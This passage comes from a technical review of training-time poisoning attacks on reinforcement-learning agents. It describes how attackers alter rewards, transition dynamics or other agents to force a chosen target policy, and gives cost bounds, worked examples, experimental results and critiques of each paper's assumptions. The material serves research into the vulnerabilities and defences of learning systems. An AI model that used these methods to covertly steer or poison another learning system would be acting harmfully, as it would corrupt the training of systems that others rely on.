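or by nothing if this is negative. The neighbour is the policy that takes action a in state s and otherwise follows the target, and μ(s) is the share of time it spends in s. Suppose the neighbour originally earns 0.2 more per step than the target, the margin is 0.1, and the neighbour spends a quarter of its time in s. Then χ is 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2. Lowering the reward for that action by 1.2, and treating every other non-target action in the same way, is a successful attack. Its cost is therefore an upper limit on the cheapest one.

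For a learner that maximises its average reward, Rakhsha and colleagues proved that

(α/2) · (largest χ) ≤ cost ≤ p-norm of all the χ values

The number α measures how similar the consequences of different actions are. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. In the paper's four-state chain, a move works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the learner lands in a random state. Two moves with different destinations share only the random part, so α is 0.1. If an attack's size is measured by its largest single change to a reward, the upper limit is 20 times the lower one. The smallest successful attack can be well below the upper limit because the attacker may also raise the rewards for target actions, as the swap in the two-state world does.

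Dynamics offer another way to lower an action's value: the attacker makes the action more likely to lead somewhere bad. Moving a probability q from a state of high value to the state of lowest value reduces the action's value by γ · q · (the difference between the two state values). By the cost measure in the previous section, this counts as a change of 2q. With the cost weights C_r for rewards and C_p for dynamics, changing the dynamics is cheaper whenever

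γ · C_r · (difference in state values) > 2 · C_p

The experiments used weights of 3 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, so attacking the dynamics took a smaller weighted change than attacking the rewards when the difference exceeded about 0.67. The upper limit for a joint attack comes from changing the dynamics where that takes the smaller weighted change and making up the rest with rewards.

The lower limit for joint attacks falls as the differences between state values grow, because rerouting the learner then achieves more. The limit also depends on how far the attacker may reduce a transition probability. In their experiments, Rakhsha and colleagues allowed a reduction to 0.0001 of the original value. For an average-reward learner in the chain, this fraction is multiplied by α, which leaves a factor of 0.00001 in the limit and brings it so close to zero that it is of almost no use to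 a defender.

An attack that changes only the dynamics may be impossible. If every action in every state earns the same reward, all policies have the same score however the attacker changes the transitions. More generally, a policy's average reward lies between the lowest and highest rewards in the environment, so the margin can't exceed the difference between them. The 2020 conference paper gives a condition that guarantees success. For each action the attacker needs to discourage, the target action must be sufficiently better than taking that action and landing in the worst state. How much better depends on the margin and on how long the target policy takes to travel between distant states. The condition makes sense because sending the learner to the worst state is about the most an attacker can do through dynamics.

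Changing the dynamics also makes the attack harder to compute. A policy's score depends on how often it visits each state, and those frequencies now depend on the attacker's changes, so the problem is no longer convex. Rakhsha and colleagues used an approximate search for the general case. If the attacker changes only the rewards and transitions of actions the target policy doesn't take, the target policy's values and visit frequencies stay fixed. The problem is then convex again and splits into a separate small problem for each state and non-target action. On a chain of 100 states, this restricted joint attack took 1.3 seconds to compute, compared with 273 seconds for the unrestricted one.

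### The chain and navigation experiments

The chain has four states and two actions, left and right, and the target policy is always to go right. Two states give a reward of 0.5 and one gives −0.5, and the researchers varied the fourth state's reward between −5 and 5. They also used a navigation task with nine states, three of which carry a penalty of 2.5. In both tasks, the reward depends on the state and not on the action, so an action matters only through the states it leads to. For these offline tests, they measured the size of an attack by the largest change to any state-action pair.

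Joint attacks could succeed with much smaller changes than attacks on rewards or dynamics alone. This is partly true by definition, since a joint attacker can always choose to change only one of the two. The experiments show that the difference can be large, at least when a unit of reward change is weighted three times as heavily as a unit of probability change. Different weights would alter the size of the difference, and also whether attacking rewards alone or dynamics alone required the smaller change.

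With a larger margin, every attack had to change the environment more. Attacks that could change rewards always succeeded, but for a learner with a discount factor of 0.99, dynamics-only attacks failed in the chain once the margin exceeded 0.75. In the conference paper, which used average reward, the limit was 0.85. The search for attacks was approximate, so a working attack might exist slightly beyond either limit. Both margins are large for a chain whose three fixed rewards span a range of 1, and an attacker may need a much smaller one, such as the 0.1 used in the online experiments.

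### Steering a learner as it learns

Rakhsha and colleagues extended the attack to online learners with little change. The attacker gives the learner rewards and next states from the altered environment instead of the real one.

The proven limit on the learner's mismatch depends on its regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over T steps. Some algorithms have sublinear regret, meaning that the shortfall per step tends to zero as T grows. The target policy is the best one in the altered environment, so every departure from it adds to the learner's regret. By the identity behind the one-state lemma, a departure in state s adds at least ε / μ(s) in the long run. If the margin ε is 0.1 and no neighbour of the target spends more than half its time in the state where it differs, each departure adds at least 0.2. A learner with a total regret of 20,000 can have departed from the target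 only about 100,000 times.

The published bound makes this precise for a learner that maximises average reward:

expected AvgMiss(T) ≤ μ_max / (ε · T) · (expected regret + 2 · V_max)

Here μ_max is the largest value of μ(s), and V_max is the largest absolute state value under the target policy, measured relative to the average. The second term allows for the learner starting and ending in favourable or unfavourable states. The table evaluates the bound using simple, made-up numbers: a μ_max of 0.5, a margin of 0.1, a V_max of 10, and two learners with expected regret of 20√T and 5√T.

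| Steps | Mismatch bound, regret 20√T | Mismatch bound, regret 5√T |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none (above 100%) | 26% |
| 1 million | 10% | 2.5% |
| 100 million | 1% | 0.25% |

The learner with a quarter of the regret has an upper bound on mismatch about a quarter as large, and that bound falls to any given level in about a sixteenth of the steps. This fits the earlier point that a more capable learner may settle on the attacker's policy sooner, but an upper bound doesn't prove that the better of two learners always settles on it first.

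The attacker's cost may also fade, depending on which feedback they alter. An attack that changes the feedback for target actions, like the swap in the two-state world, incurs a cost for as long as the learner takes those actions. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore restrict the online attacker to changing feedback for non-target actions, so that the attacker incurs a cost only when the learner departs from the target. With p = 1, the average cost is at most the mismatch bound multiplied by the largest cost of any single change. If that largest cost is 2, the average cost per step over a million steps is at most 0.2 for the first learner in the table and at most 0.05 for the second.

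The restriction reverses the offline ranking of attacks. In the chain and navigation experiments, the unrestricted joint attack had a much lower cost offline because it could also improve the target actions. Online, its total cost grew in proportion to time, while the restricted attack steered the learner to the target policy and its average cost stayed low. These results are averages over 20 runs, and the attacker used no knowledge of the learning algorithm.

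Rakhsha and colleagues tested two learners. For UCRL, an algorithm with a proven limit on its regret, the average mismatch with the target and the average attack cost both kept falling. Q-learning, which adjusts its Q values directly after each step, reached a plateau. It took a random action with a fixed probability of 0.001. With two actions, about half of those random choices, or one step in 2,000, would depart from the target and keep adding to the attack cost indefinitely.

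The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. The regret bound for UCRL that Rakhsha and colleagues quote is

regret ≤ 34 · D · |S| · √(|A| · T · log(T/q))

with probability at least 1 − q, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. D is the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to reach from one another. For four states, two actions, a diameter of 4, q = 0.05 and the same μ_max and margin as before, the mismatch bound stays above 100 per cent for the first 335 million steps. It reaches 10 per cent after about 40 billion. The theorem shows that the attack must eventually succeed against such a learner, but the evidence that it succeeds in a practical time comes from the simulations.

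### Changes that depend on the learner's current values

The attacks described so far use a fixed altered environment, so the same action in the same state always has the same altered reward and transition probabilities, however much the learner has learned. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who sees the learner's whole table of Q values at every step and uses it to choose each reward change, up to a limit Δ. This attacker also knows the environment and the Q-learning algorithm, and is uncertain only about the outcomes of future random events.

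The limit leads to a guarantee of safety. Adding Δ to every reward forever would raise every Q value by Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ / (1 − γ). No sequence of permitted changes can push a value further than that in the long run, upwards or downwards. To make one action overtake another, the most an attacker can do is raise the first and lower the second, which closes a gap of 2Δ / (1 − γ). If the smallest gap between the best and second-best actions in any state is g, the learner will therefore end up with its original best policy whenever

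Δ < (1 − γ) · g / 2

In the two-state world, the gap is 1 and γ is 0.9, so changes smaller than 0.05 can never permanently change the learner's policy. Zhang and colleagues give a second threshold for a particular target policy, based on the largest gap the attacker has to overturn rather than the smallest gap anywhere. An attacker whose changes stay below this threshold can't maintain the target policy, although the learner might not settle on its original policy either.

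They also proved that a fixed attack succeeds when Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap, which is 0.95 in the two-state world. Fixed changes of slightly more than 0.5 are enough there, because raising one reward and lowering the other by that amount reverses their order. The theorems don't settle whether an adaptive attacker could succeed with a Δ between 0.05 and 0.5.

The paper's main example is a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk into the wall whenever it is in the leftmost state. No attack works if the attacker's changes are limited to less than 0.0069, and a fixed attack is guaranteed to work if the limit is above 0.132. In simulations, attacks still succeeded with a limit of 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary.

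Zhang and colleagues measure success by counting the steps on which the learner's Q values don't yet produce the target policy. When reward changes were limited to 0.2, a fixed attack left an average of 9,430 such steps out of 100,000. With a limit of 1, an adaptive attack left 30, and a version improved with deep reinforcement learning left 13. A looser limit helped fixed attacks only slightly, so most of the difference comes from adapting. But with a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. A change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal and ten times the penalty for a move, so it would stand out to anyone who inspected the rewards.

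Fixed attacks are slow because they depend on the learner to explore. In this chain, the target policy moves right everywhere except at the wall, so a learner that has adopted most of the policy will reach the wall only through an unlikely run of random moves to the left. If it acts at random on 10 per cent of steps, each extra state multiplies the expected wait by about 19. An adaptive attacker can first make the state at the wall attractive, let the learner walk there, and then teach it the target action. In chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps before success grew roughly exponentially with the number of states for the best fixed attack the researchers found, and linearly for the adaptive attacks.

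The proof shows that adaptive attacks are fast only when the attacker targets a few states. Its bound contains the factor (|A|/e)^k, where |A| is the number of actions, e is the learner's rate of random action and k is the number of target states. With four actions and a rate of 0.1, each target state multiplies this factor by 40, so it exceeds 100 million for five target states. In practice the attack was faster than the bound suggests. On a 10-by-10 grid, it imposed one of its two target policies in about 1,000 steps, and a version improved by deep reinforcement learning needed about 500. Deep reinforcement learning that didn't start from this attack failed to achieve all the target actions in any of the four tests, because it only found the target states that the learner visited often.

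### How much the results depend on their assumptions

"Full knowledge" means something different in each of these papers. The attacker in the 2019 paper by Ma and colleagues needs to know the dataset and the learner's method, but not the real environment, because the learner trains only on the dataset. Anyone who can edit a shared dataset and knows which standard algorithm will use it has nearly this much knowledge. Rakhsha and colleagues assume the attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities, which is plausible for a simulator but much less plausible for a city's traffic. The adaptive attacker needs the most knowledge, because they must read the learner's memory at every step.

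Zhang and colleagues motivate their work with chatbots that learn from the mood of users' replies, and mention Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users quickly taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks. A hostile user of such a system can alter a reward by writing an angry reply, but only in their own conversations. The example therefore supports the claim that outsiders can change rewards, but not the assumption that they can adapt to the learner's Q values, which users can't see.

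A margin protects the attacker against some of their own mistakes. If their estimate of each reward is wrong by at most 0.04, their estimate of each policy's average reward is also wrong by at most 0.04, and the estimated difference between two policies' averages is wrong by at most 0.08. An attack designed for a margin of 0.1 would still succeed. Errors in the transition probabilities are harder to allow for, because they change how often every policy visits every state. Rakhsha and colleagues suggest future work on attacks that require less knowledge of the environment.

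The environments are also small. Apart from the vehicle, those in the main experiments have between two and about a hundred states, and the learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action. The proof that a reward attack always exists relies on these separate entries, which let the attacker choose any table of Q values. A neural network shares parameters across states, so it can't represent every possible table, and changing the reward in one state may alter its estimates in others. The vehicle's learner is mildly restricted in the same way, and the attacker already had to choose its target policy with care. Only one attacked learner in these four papers uses a neural network, a deep Q-network that balances a pole, in the appendix to the paper by Zhang and colleagues. They froze all but its last layer, and the attack aimed only to make it perform badly, so the test gives little evidence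 about whether an attacker could impose a chosen policy on a deep learner.

The third assumption is that the learner converges in the altered environment. An attack on dynamics can undermine this. If the attacker makes some transitions very rare, states become hard to reach, which increases the diameter and the regret bound for a learner such as UCRL. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the attacker has to balance this effect against the time available. The safety guarantee for small reward changes also requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace, but the experiments in the same paper used a constant rate of 0.9. With a constant rate, Q values keep fluctuating in an environment with random outcomes, so chance alone can push them beyond the limits in the theorem.

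The mismatch bound requires a regret guarantee, so for a learner without one, only an experiment can show whether the attack succeeds. Rakhsha and colleagues ran their experiments on UCRL and Q-learning, and they acknowledge that they can't tell from the results which kinds of learning algorithm are most vulnerable.

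## Attackers who learn what to change by watching the learner

An attacker who can't calculate the right changes in advance can look for them by trial and error. In a series of papers from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning program. It makes small changes to the environment, observes how the learner's behaviour changes, and gradually finds a sequence that leads to the target behaviour. It doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, and one version doesn't need a model of the environment either, but the attacker does need practice, usually a great deal of it.

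### One learner inside another

*Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the two-level arrangement that the later papers share. On the lower level, a learner crosses the hilly grid that Bector and colleagues also used, and loses a point for every move. On the upper level, the attacker raises or lowers cells. Its state is the learner's current behaviour plus all the changes to the terrain so far. After each of the attacker's actions, the learner trains on the new terrain for a while, and its resulting behaviour becomes part of the attacker's next state. The attacker treats the learner as part of its own environment, so it doesn't need to know how the learner updates its values.

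This attack, called TEPA, falls between the offline and online attacks of the previous section because it acts at intervals. The attacker can respond to the learner's progress without seeing or changing every step. Xu and colleagues, and later Bector and colleagues, chose to alter the dynamics because outsiders may be unable to change the rewards.

The attacker has two aims, a learner that follows the target and terrain that stays close to the original, and TEPA combines them into one cost. Let T₀ be the original dynamics, T the altered ones, π the learner's current policy and π† the target policy. The cost compares the learner's actual situation (T and π) with the attacker's ideal, in which the learner follows the target on untouched terrain (T₀ and π†). It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

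KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

The probability of a particular next state and next action is a transition probability multiplied by an action probability. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the cost splits into two parts:

cost = average of KL(T ‖ T₀) + average of KL(π ‖ π†)

Both averages run over the situations the learner encounters. Separating the two terms helps show why Bector and colleagues later objected to a single number. A terrain term of 0.2 with a policy term of 1 gives the same cost as a terrain term of 1 with a policy term of 0.2, although the first attack may have failed and the second succeeded. The averages also omit changes in places the learner stops visiting. If a new hill makes the learner abandon a shortcut, the altered moves there no longer count toward the cost, however high the hill is.

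In the hilly grid, the learner took the target action in 95 per cent of the target states by the end of training. Two versions of Zhang and colleagues' adaptive reward attack reached 85 and 40 per cent. The version that reached 85 per cent also froze the learner's Q values in each state once the learner had learned the target action there, which requires control over the learner. This suggests that altering the dynamics is at least as effective as altering rewards in this grid, but without a common scale for altitudes and rewards, we can't tell which attack changed less.

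A second test used flat ground and adapted the two goals from Ma and colleagues' 2019 experiment. The attacker again wanted the learner to choose the more distant goal. TEPA succeeded in 94 per cent of target states, but some of the changes were drastic. In one, the attacker added 0.793 to the probability that a particular move would leave the learner where it was. By Rakhsha and colleagues' measure, this is a change of 1.59 out of a possible 2. The attacker's cost function rewards small changes, but forcing the target behaviour may still require large ones.

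### Practising on a substitute

In TEPA, an attacker who doesn't know the learner's algorithm first practises on a substitute whose algorithm they know. Xu and colleagues argue that this should work because the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm only affects how efficiently a learner finds it. An environment that misleads one learner should therefore mislead another. The argument depends on both learners having enough time and exploration to find the best policy, the same condition that limited the known-environment attacks.

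Xu and colleagues tested the attack on three simple algorithms. Q-learning and Sarsa update their values after every move, while Monte Carlo learning waits until the end of an episode. The attacker achieved more than 80 per cent success against all three within 3,000 steps, whichever algorithm it had practised on. Practice on a Q-learner transferred best, and practice on a Monte Carlo learner transferred worst. They attribute this partly to Q-learners exploring more, but they list the same rate of random exploration for all three algorithms, so testing this explanation would require varying only exploration.

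In the strictest version, the attacker saw only the learner's moves and used a neural network to infer its policy from them. The attacker practised on a Q-learner and then attacked Sarsa and Monte Carlo learners. Its success rate eventually matched that of the white-box attack but rose more slowly, partly because it had to collect moves before responding.

TEPA still requires the environment's transition probabilities, since the cost can't be computed without them. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2022), in *Spiking Pitch Black*, removed this requirement. Their attacker can alter some physical settings of the environment, such as altitude or wind, but doesn't know in advance how those settings affect movement. A neural network condenses a recorded sequence of states and actions into a short list of numbers. It trains by using this summary to predict both the learner's next action and the environment's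 next state, so the summary has to carry information about both. The attacker then compares the summary of the learner's recent behaviour with the summary of a run in which the target policy acts in the original environment:

cost = (1 − ω) · (1 − similarity of the summaries) + ω · (change in the settings)

The change in the settings is measured as a share of the largest change allowed, and ω sets its weight. The second term is necessary because the summary only reflects changes that have affected the learner's behaviour. Otherwise, the attacker could alter the rest of the environment without penalty.

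On the hilly grid, the attack was about as successful as TEPA, but it always reshaped the terrain considerably. When ω was 0, the terrain had moved 54 per cent of the maximum distance from the original by the time the learner took every target action. This fell to 45 per cent when ω was 0.1 and to 40 per cent when ω was 0.5. Most of the reduction therefore came from counting the changes at all. The further reduction from 0.1 to 0.5 was no larger than the spread in the results, and training took 800 episodes instead of 300.

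Xu and colleagues also attacked deep learners in Lunar Lander, where the learner must land a spacecraft between two flags. The attacker controlled the wind and wanted the craft to hover near the right-hand flag for at least 1,000 steps. It changed the wind once every 80 episodes. The table shows how many changes it took for the learner's behaviour to reach 90 per cent similarity with the target. DQN is the deep Q-network from the 2017 Pong experiment, and PPO and VPG are algorithms that adjust a policy directly.

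| Learner used for practice | Attack on DQN | Attack on PPO | Attack on VPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| PPO | 2 | 3 | 10 |

The results varied with the learner under attack, but not visibly with the choice of practice learner. Xu and colleagues attribute the variation to how often each algorithm updates its policy. DQN learns at every step, while VPG updates only once per episode, from the total return. On the grid, Monte Carlo learners were likewise slower to adopt the target than the two algorithms that learn from every move. Both findings fit the regret bound for known environments, which is tighter for faster learners.

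The attacker's own network produces the summaries used to measure success, and the attacker trains to make them more similar. If a summary missed an important difference in behaviour, the attack would look better than it was. Xu and colleagues plotted 500 runs each from the attacked learners and the target policy, and the two sets overlapped, but the plots used the same summaries. More reassuringly, they report that attacked DQN and PPO learners also followed the target trajectories in the original environment. A count of how often the craft hovered for 1,000 steps would be stronger evidence.

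### A route the learner has no reason to take

The early attacks in the hilly grid had an easier task because the target path was as short as the learner's preferred one. Only the terrain made it unattractive, so the learner had no reason to avoid that path once the attacker had altered the terrain. Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave the attacker a harder problem in *Should Importance of an Attack's Future be Determined by its Current Success?*, and Bector and colleagues extended this work in their 2024 paper on constructive training-time attacks. Their target path is three times as long as the shortest one, so it would be a poor choice even on flat ground, and the original terrain also obstructs it.

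Suppose the shortest path takes three moves and the target path takes nine. If every move succeeds, the learner loses 3 points on the shortest path and 9 on the target path. If a failed move leaves the learner where it was, a move that succeeds with probability q takes 1/q attempts on average. Without discounting, the attacker has to reduce the average success rate on the shortest path below one in three before the learner loses fewer points on the target path, even if every move on the target path succeeds. If the two paths were equally short, a slight difference in success rates would be enough.

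The attacker can't set these success rates individually either. The experiments use a grid of 16 cells with 24 pairs of neighbouring cells, but the attacker can adjust only the 16 altitudes. Raising one cell changes the success rates of moves between it and all its neighbours, so blocking the short path may also make the target path harder to follow.

Bector and colleagues present undesirable targets as the main novelty, which slightly overstates the case. The two-goal test in the 2021 paper already made a learner walk to a goal it would not otherwise have chosen, and a lander made to hover forever loses its reward for landing. However, their target does combine two obstacles, a route that gives the learner less reward and terrain that hinders it.

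### Using foresight to limit effort

The new attack, called γDDPG, is a version of deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard algorithm for learning actions that vary continuously, such as changes in altitude. The attacker's reward depends only on how closely the learner follows the target. Effort enters through the attacker's discount factor γ, which most algorithms keep fixed. (The learner has a discount factor of its own, which doesn't change.)

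In γDDPG, the attacker's discount factor, γ, rises when the terrain has moved far from the original and falls when the learner is close to the target behaviour. With γ at 0.8, a reward five steps away counts for about a third of its full value, and at 0.99 it counts for 95 per cent. An attacker that has got good results from small changes therefore gives less weight to later rewards and looks for improvements near the current terrain. If it has made large changes with little success, it gives later rewards more weight and can consider moving to a very different terrain. Bector and colleagues suggest that adjusting γ also helps with uncertainty, since an attacker's predictions about distant rewards are likely to be unreliable when it can't see inside the learner.

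The discount factor doesn't directly limit effort. An attacker with a low discount factor might prefer a large change that works at once to a small one that works later. In the tests with fixed discount factors from 0.80 to 0.99, the lower values led to slightly higher effort. The firm limit comes from a separate rule that caps how far the attacker can move each cell in one step. The discount factor mostly influences how the attacker searches within that limit.

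To adjust γ, the attacker needs to measure how far the learner's behaviour is from the target policy's. Bector and colleagues compared two measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence rate and the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves. Suppose the target policy would certainly bring the learner to a particular cell after a few moves. If the learner ends up one cell away, the Wasserstein distance is 1, and if it ends up three cells away, the distance is 3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite in both cases, because the distributions don't overlap and the formula ignores which cells are close together. The Wasserstein distance also changes little when the probabilities change little. This is useful because γDDPG estimates the learner's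 policy only roughly, from the last action the learner took in each cell, and the policy may have changed since.

Bector and colleagues tried each measure in two forms. One compares the learner's current behaviour on the altered terrain with the ideal, so it reflects both accuracy and effort. The other assumes that the learner already follows the target and measures only the effect of the altered terrain, so it reflects effort alone. In 2023 they preferred the effort-only Wasserstein version because it changed the terrain least. In 2024, when they tested the trained attackers on new learners, that version finished with an accuracy of about 0.5, against about 0.65 for its Kullback–Leibler counterpart, and they switched to the Wasserstein version that includes accuracy. The Wasserstein distance did better in one form than in the other, so the evidence for it as a general choice is mixed.

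### How γDDPG performed

For the final tests, Bector and colleagues ran 20 attacks with the best strategy that each kind of attacker had found. The learner started from the same random seed as in the attacker's training in ten of these attacks, and from different seeds in the other ten. The Wasserstein version that includes accuracy had higher average accuracy and lower average effort than every other version in all 20 attacks. A fixed discount factor of 0.90, the best of the fixed values, gave a final accuracy of about 0.65, which was too low for the learner to follow the whole path.

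During training, a fixed discount factor of 0.90 gave better accuracy than any adaptive version. The Wasserstein version's advantage appeared only when the attackers met new learners, which Bector and colleagues regard as better generalisation. That may be right, but the 20 test attacks all reuse one trained strategy per method. The significance test gives a probability of about one in a million for each comparison, the smallest value possible with 20 pairs, because one side won all of them. This is strong evidence that the trained Wasserstein strategy is better than the others, but much weaker evidence that retraining would produce the same ranking.

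A larger weakness in the comparison with TEPA is that Bector and colleagues trained TEPA with only one random seed, but γDDPG with four, because TEPA took so long to train. According to the 2023 version, TEPA's attacks took 180 times as long to carry out as γDDPG's. In its one run, TEPA stopped improving after about 11,000 practice attacks and was still stuck after about 20,000. It finished behind γDDPG on accuracy and time. One run can't show whether TEPA usually gets stuck on this kind of target or did so here by chance.

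The two attackers differ in more than their discount factors. TEPA represents the learner by its recent paths, while γDDPG uses the learner's last action in every cell and a network that Bector and colleagues trained beforehand. The original TEPA experiments used learners that mostly exploited what they knew, but the learners here explored heavily at first. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Comparing fixed and adaptive discounting within γDDPG is a better test of the new idea, because both versions used four seeds and were otherwise designed the same way.

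The effort-only Wasserstein version reduced its effort to zero by the last steps. Effort counts only the latest changes, so the attacker had stopped altering the terrain but had not necessarily restored it.

### One change for a whole group

An attacker who alters a shared environment affects everyone who learns in it. In *Poisoning the Well*, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked whether one sequence of changes could lead a group of learners to the same target behaviour. They suggest the example of a company that wants all players of its computer game to develop the same habits, and that changes the game for every player with each new release.

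Learners respond differently, so a change that advances the attack on one may hinder it on another. The attacker represents each learner's behaviour as a probability distribution and computes the barycentre of these distributions, an average based on the Wasserstein distance. This average has the same size for 3 learners as for 20, so an attacker trained on one group can be used on another without redesign. For comparison, Bector and colleagues extended TEPA by listing every learner's behaviour in full.

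The experiments covered three kinds of group. In an "implicit collective", each learner trains alone in its own copy of the environment. In a "collective", learners share one grid and one neural network, and the network receives input that identifies the learner it is controlling. A "swarm collective" is the same but without this input, so all its members follow one shared policy.

| Group | Accuracy with the average | Accuracy with full lists |
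|---|---|---|
| Implicit collective | 1.0 for groups of 3 to 20 | 1.0 for one learner, falling as the group grows to 3 |
| Collective | Above 0.8 | About 0.9 for 3 learners, 0.4 to 0.6 for larger groups |
| Swarm collective | Above 0.9 in most cases | About 0.9 for 3 learners, 0.6 to 0.8 for larger groups |

The full lists contain more information but led to worse attacks in larger groups, probably because the attacker had too much to learn from. In the two shared-grid settings, accuracy under the averaging method dropped after each change to the terrain, recovered as the learners adapted, and reached a new high before the next change. A defender who looked only just after a change might therefore conclude that the attack was failing.

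The implicit collective provides the strongest evidence about independent learners because its members learn separately. The attack succeeded on collectives of up to 20 learners, with effort below 0.15 by the end. However, the learners gave the target actions a probability of only about 0.5, so they would often leave the path if they kept sampling their actions. Success against a swarm is less surprising, because 20 agents that share one policy are closer to a single learner.

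Attackers trained on one group size transferred well to others for the implicit collective and the swarm. In the ordinary collective, attackers trained on 3 learners lost accuracy against 20, although the decline was gradual. All the groups contained learners of the same kind with the same task, and no learner joined or left during the attack. Players in a real game differ much more, and Bector and colleagues leave mixed and changing groups to future work.

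### Unknown learners and changes to rewards

An attacker can steer an unknown learner more simply by changing its rewards. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered an attacker who sees each state, action and reward but doesn't know the learner's algorithm, the environment's dynamics or its reward function. The attacker also has too little memory and computing power to learn from what it sees. Their example is a system that gets its rewards from people, one of whom gives malicious feedback.

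The attacker subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the distance between the learner's action and the target action:

altered reward = R(s, a) − Δ · d(a, π†(s))

The distance d is 0 for the target action and at most 1. With discrete actions, d is 1 for every other action, and with continuous actions it grows as the action moves away from the target. The attacker doesn't need to know R, because it only subtracts from whatever reward arrives. As in the bandit attacks of 2018, the attacker doesn't change the reward for the target action, so it interferes less as the learner comes to prefer that action.

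Xu and Singh proved a guarantee that covers any learner efficient enough to master the altered environment. Suppose that over T steps, such a learner's actions are on average within a distance δ of the best ones, except with a small probability p. If the target policy is the best policy under the altered rewards, then

average distance from the target ≤ δ + p

total change in rewards ≤ (δ + p) · T · Δ

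To prove the bound, note that the average distance is at most δ when learning goes well and at most 1 when it goes badly, which happens with probability p. The penalty on each step is Δ times the distance, so the total is at most Δ(δ + p) times the number of steps. If δ + p is 0.05 and Δ is 2, for example, the attacker changes the rewards by at most 100,000 over a million steps, or 0.1 per step. The bound is useful because it depends only on how well the learner learns, not on how it works.

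The attack depends mainly on the condition that the target is the best policy, which an attacker who doesn't know the environment can't check in advance. In the two-state world, where staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, a penalty slightly above 1 for staying makes the learner move. If the attacker guesses 0.8, staying still earns 0.2, so the learner keeps choosing it. The attacker then applies the penalty on nearly every step without getting the behaviour it wants. Rakhsha and colleagues calculated the necessary penalty in 2020, but that requires knowing the environment. Without that knowledge, the attacker can only guess or watch how the learner responds.

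Xu and Singh report that small changes made several deep learners take actions close to the target during training, on tasks that included MountainCar and the simulated robot Half Cheetah. They describe their method as the first black-box targeted attack on deep reinforcement learning. The 2022 attack on Lunar Lander already fits that description, so the claim is more accurate if limited to attacks on rewards.

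Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker that faces a sequence of learners in the same environment. The attacker starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learners' algorithms, and it sees each learner's actions but not its internal workings. They proved that their attack, U2, can perform nearly as well as the best white-box attack known at the time. An attacker's initial ignorance of the environment is therefore no lasting protection if the attacker can change the rewards and has time to gather experience of the environment.

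### What "black-box" leaves open

All these papers use the term "black-box", but their attackers have very different kinds of access. The table shows what each attacker can see and change, and where it gets its experience.

| Attack | Knowledge of the environment | What it changes | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEPA | Full dynamics | Altitudes | On a substitute learner |
| *Spiking Pitch Black* | Observed states only | Altitudes or wind | On a substitute learner |
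| γDDPG | Full dynamics | Altitudes | On thousands of fresh learners |
| *Poisoning the Well* | Full dynamics | Altitudes | On fresh groups |
| Xu and Singh | States, actions and rewards as they occur | Rewards | None |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2021 | None at first | Rewards | On the learners it attacks |

In γDDPG, only the learner is a black box to the attacker. Bector and colleagues state that the attacker can read the environment's dynamics at any time, and it can also adjust the altitude of every cell. Few outsiders could do this to a physical place, but the supplier of a simulator or someone who runs the environment as a service could do it easily. The attacks seem most realistic in these settings, but such an attacker may also be able to alter observations or rewards as well as the dynamics.

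The amount of practice is harder to justify. Each practice attack on a new learner has up to 15 steps, and the learner trains for 80 episodes between steps. In the 20,000 practice attacks of the TEPA comparison, the attacker could therefore observe up to 24 million episodes of learning, all on a grid of 16 cells. An outsider who gets one chance to interfere with a company's training run would have to practise elsewhere, on a copy of the environment and with learners that respond in roughly the same way. Once practice is over, the real attack takes little computing. For *Spiking Pitch Black*, Xu and colleagues report about 23 hours of training and 30 seconds for the attack.

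Practice may also give the attacker information that it couldn't get in a real attack. *Poisoning the Well* points out that earlier attackers received rewards computed from the substitute learner's true policy, even though they had no access to the learner's policy later. Bector and colleagues therefore introduced an "ultra-blackbox" setting, in which the attacker judges its success from visible behaviour alone. In the workshop version, they applied it to the two kinds of group that share a grid, but not to the implicit collective. For γDDPG, they chose which strategy to test by its accuracy, which they computed outside the attacker from the learner's actual probabilities. An attacker without those probabilities might pick a worse strategy.

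The transfer tests cover only some of the differences an attacker would meet. The tests of TEPA and its successor changed the learning algorithm between practice and attack, and those of γDDPG changed the random seed, but the grid and the learner's task stayed the same. Nobody monitored for tampering, and the learner kept learning as usual through every change in the terrain. Xu and colleagues mention existing learning methods that detect shifts in the environment and adapt to them, but they didn't test their attack against any.

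It is also unclear how long the effect would last. Suppose the γDDPG attacker restores the original terrain after the learner has adopted the long path. A learner that is still training would find that the short path again earns more reward, and could return to it. If training has stopped, the learner would keep trying to follow the long path, but many of its moves might fail because that path is difficult on the original terrain. The attacker would get the full target behaviour only if the altered terrain stayed in place, or if the target behaviour also worked on the original terrain, as hovering did in Lunar Lander.

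## Steering a learner through the other agents it trains with

An attacker who can't alter a learner's rewards or the terrain it crosses may still control somebody it meets there, such as another driver or an opponent in a game. The learner's rewards and next states depend partly on what that other agent does. If the other agent, or peer, follows a fixed policy, the learner faces an ordinary decision process with

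R̂(s, a) = Σ π₁(b | s) · R(s, a, b)

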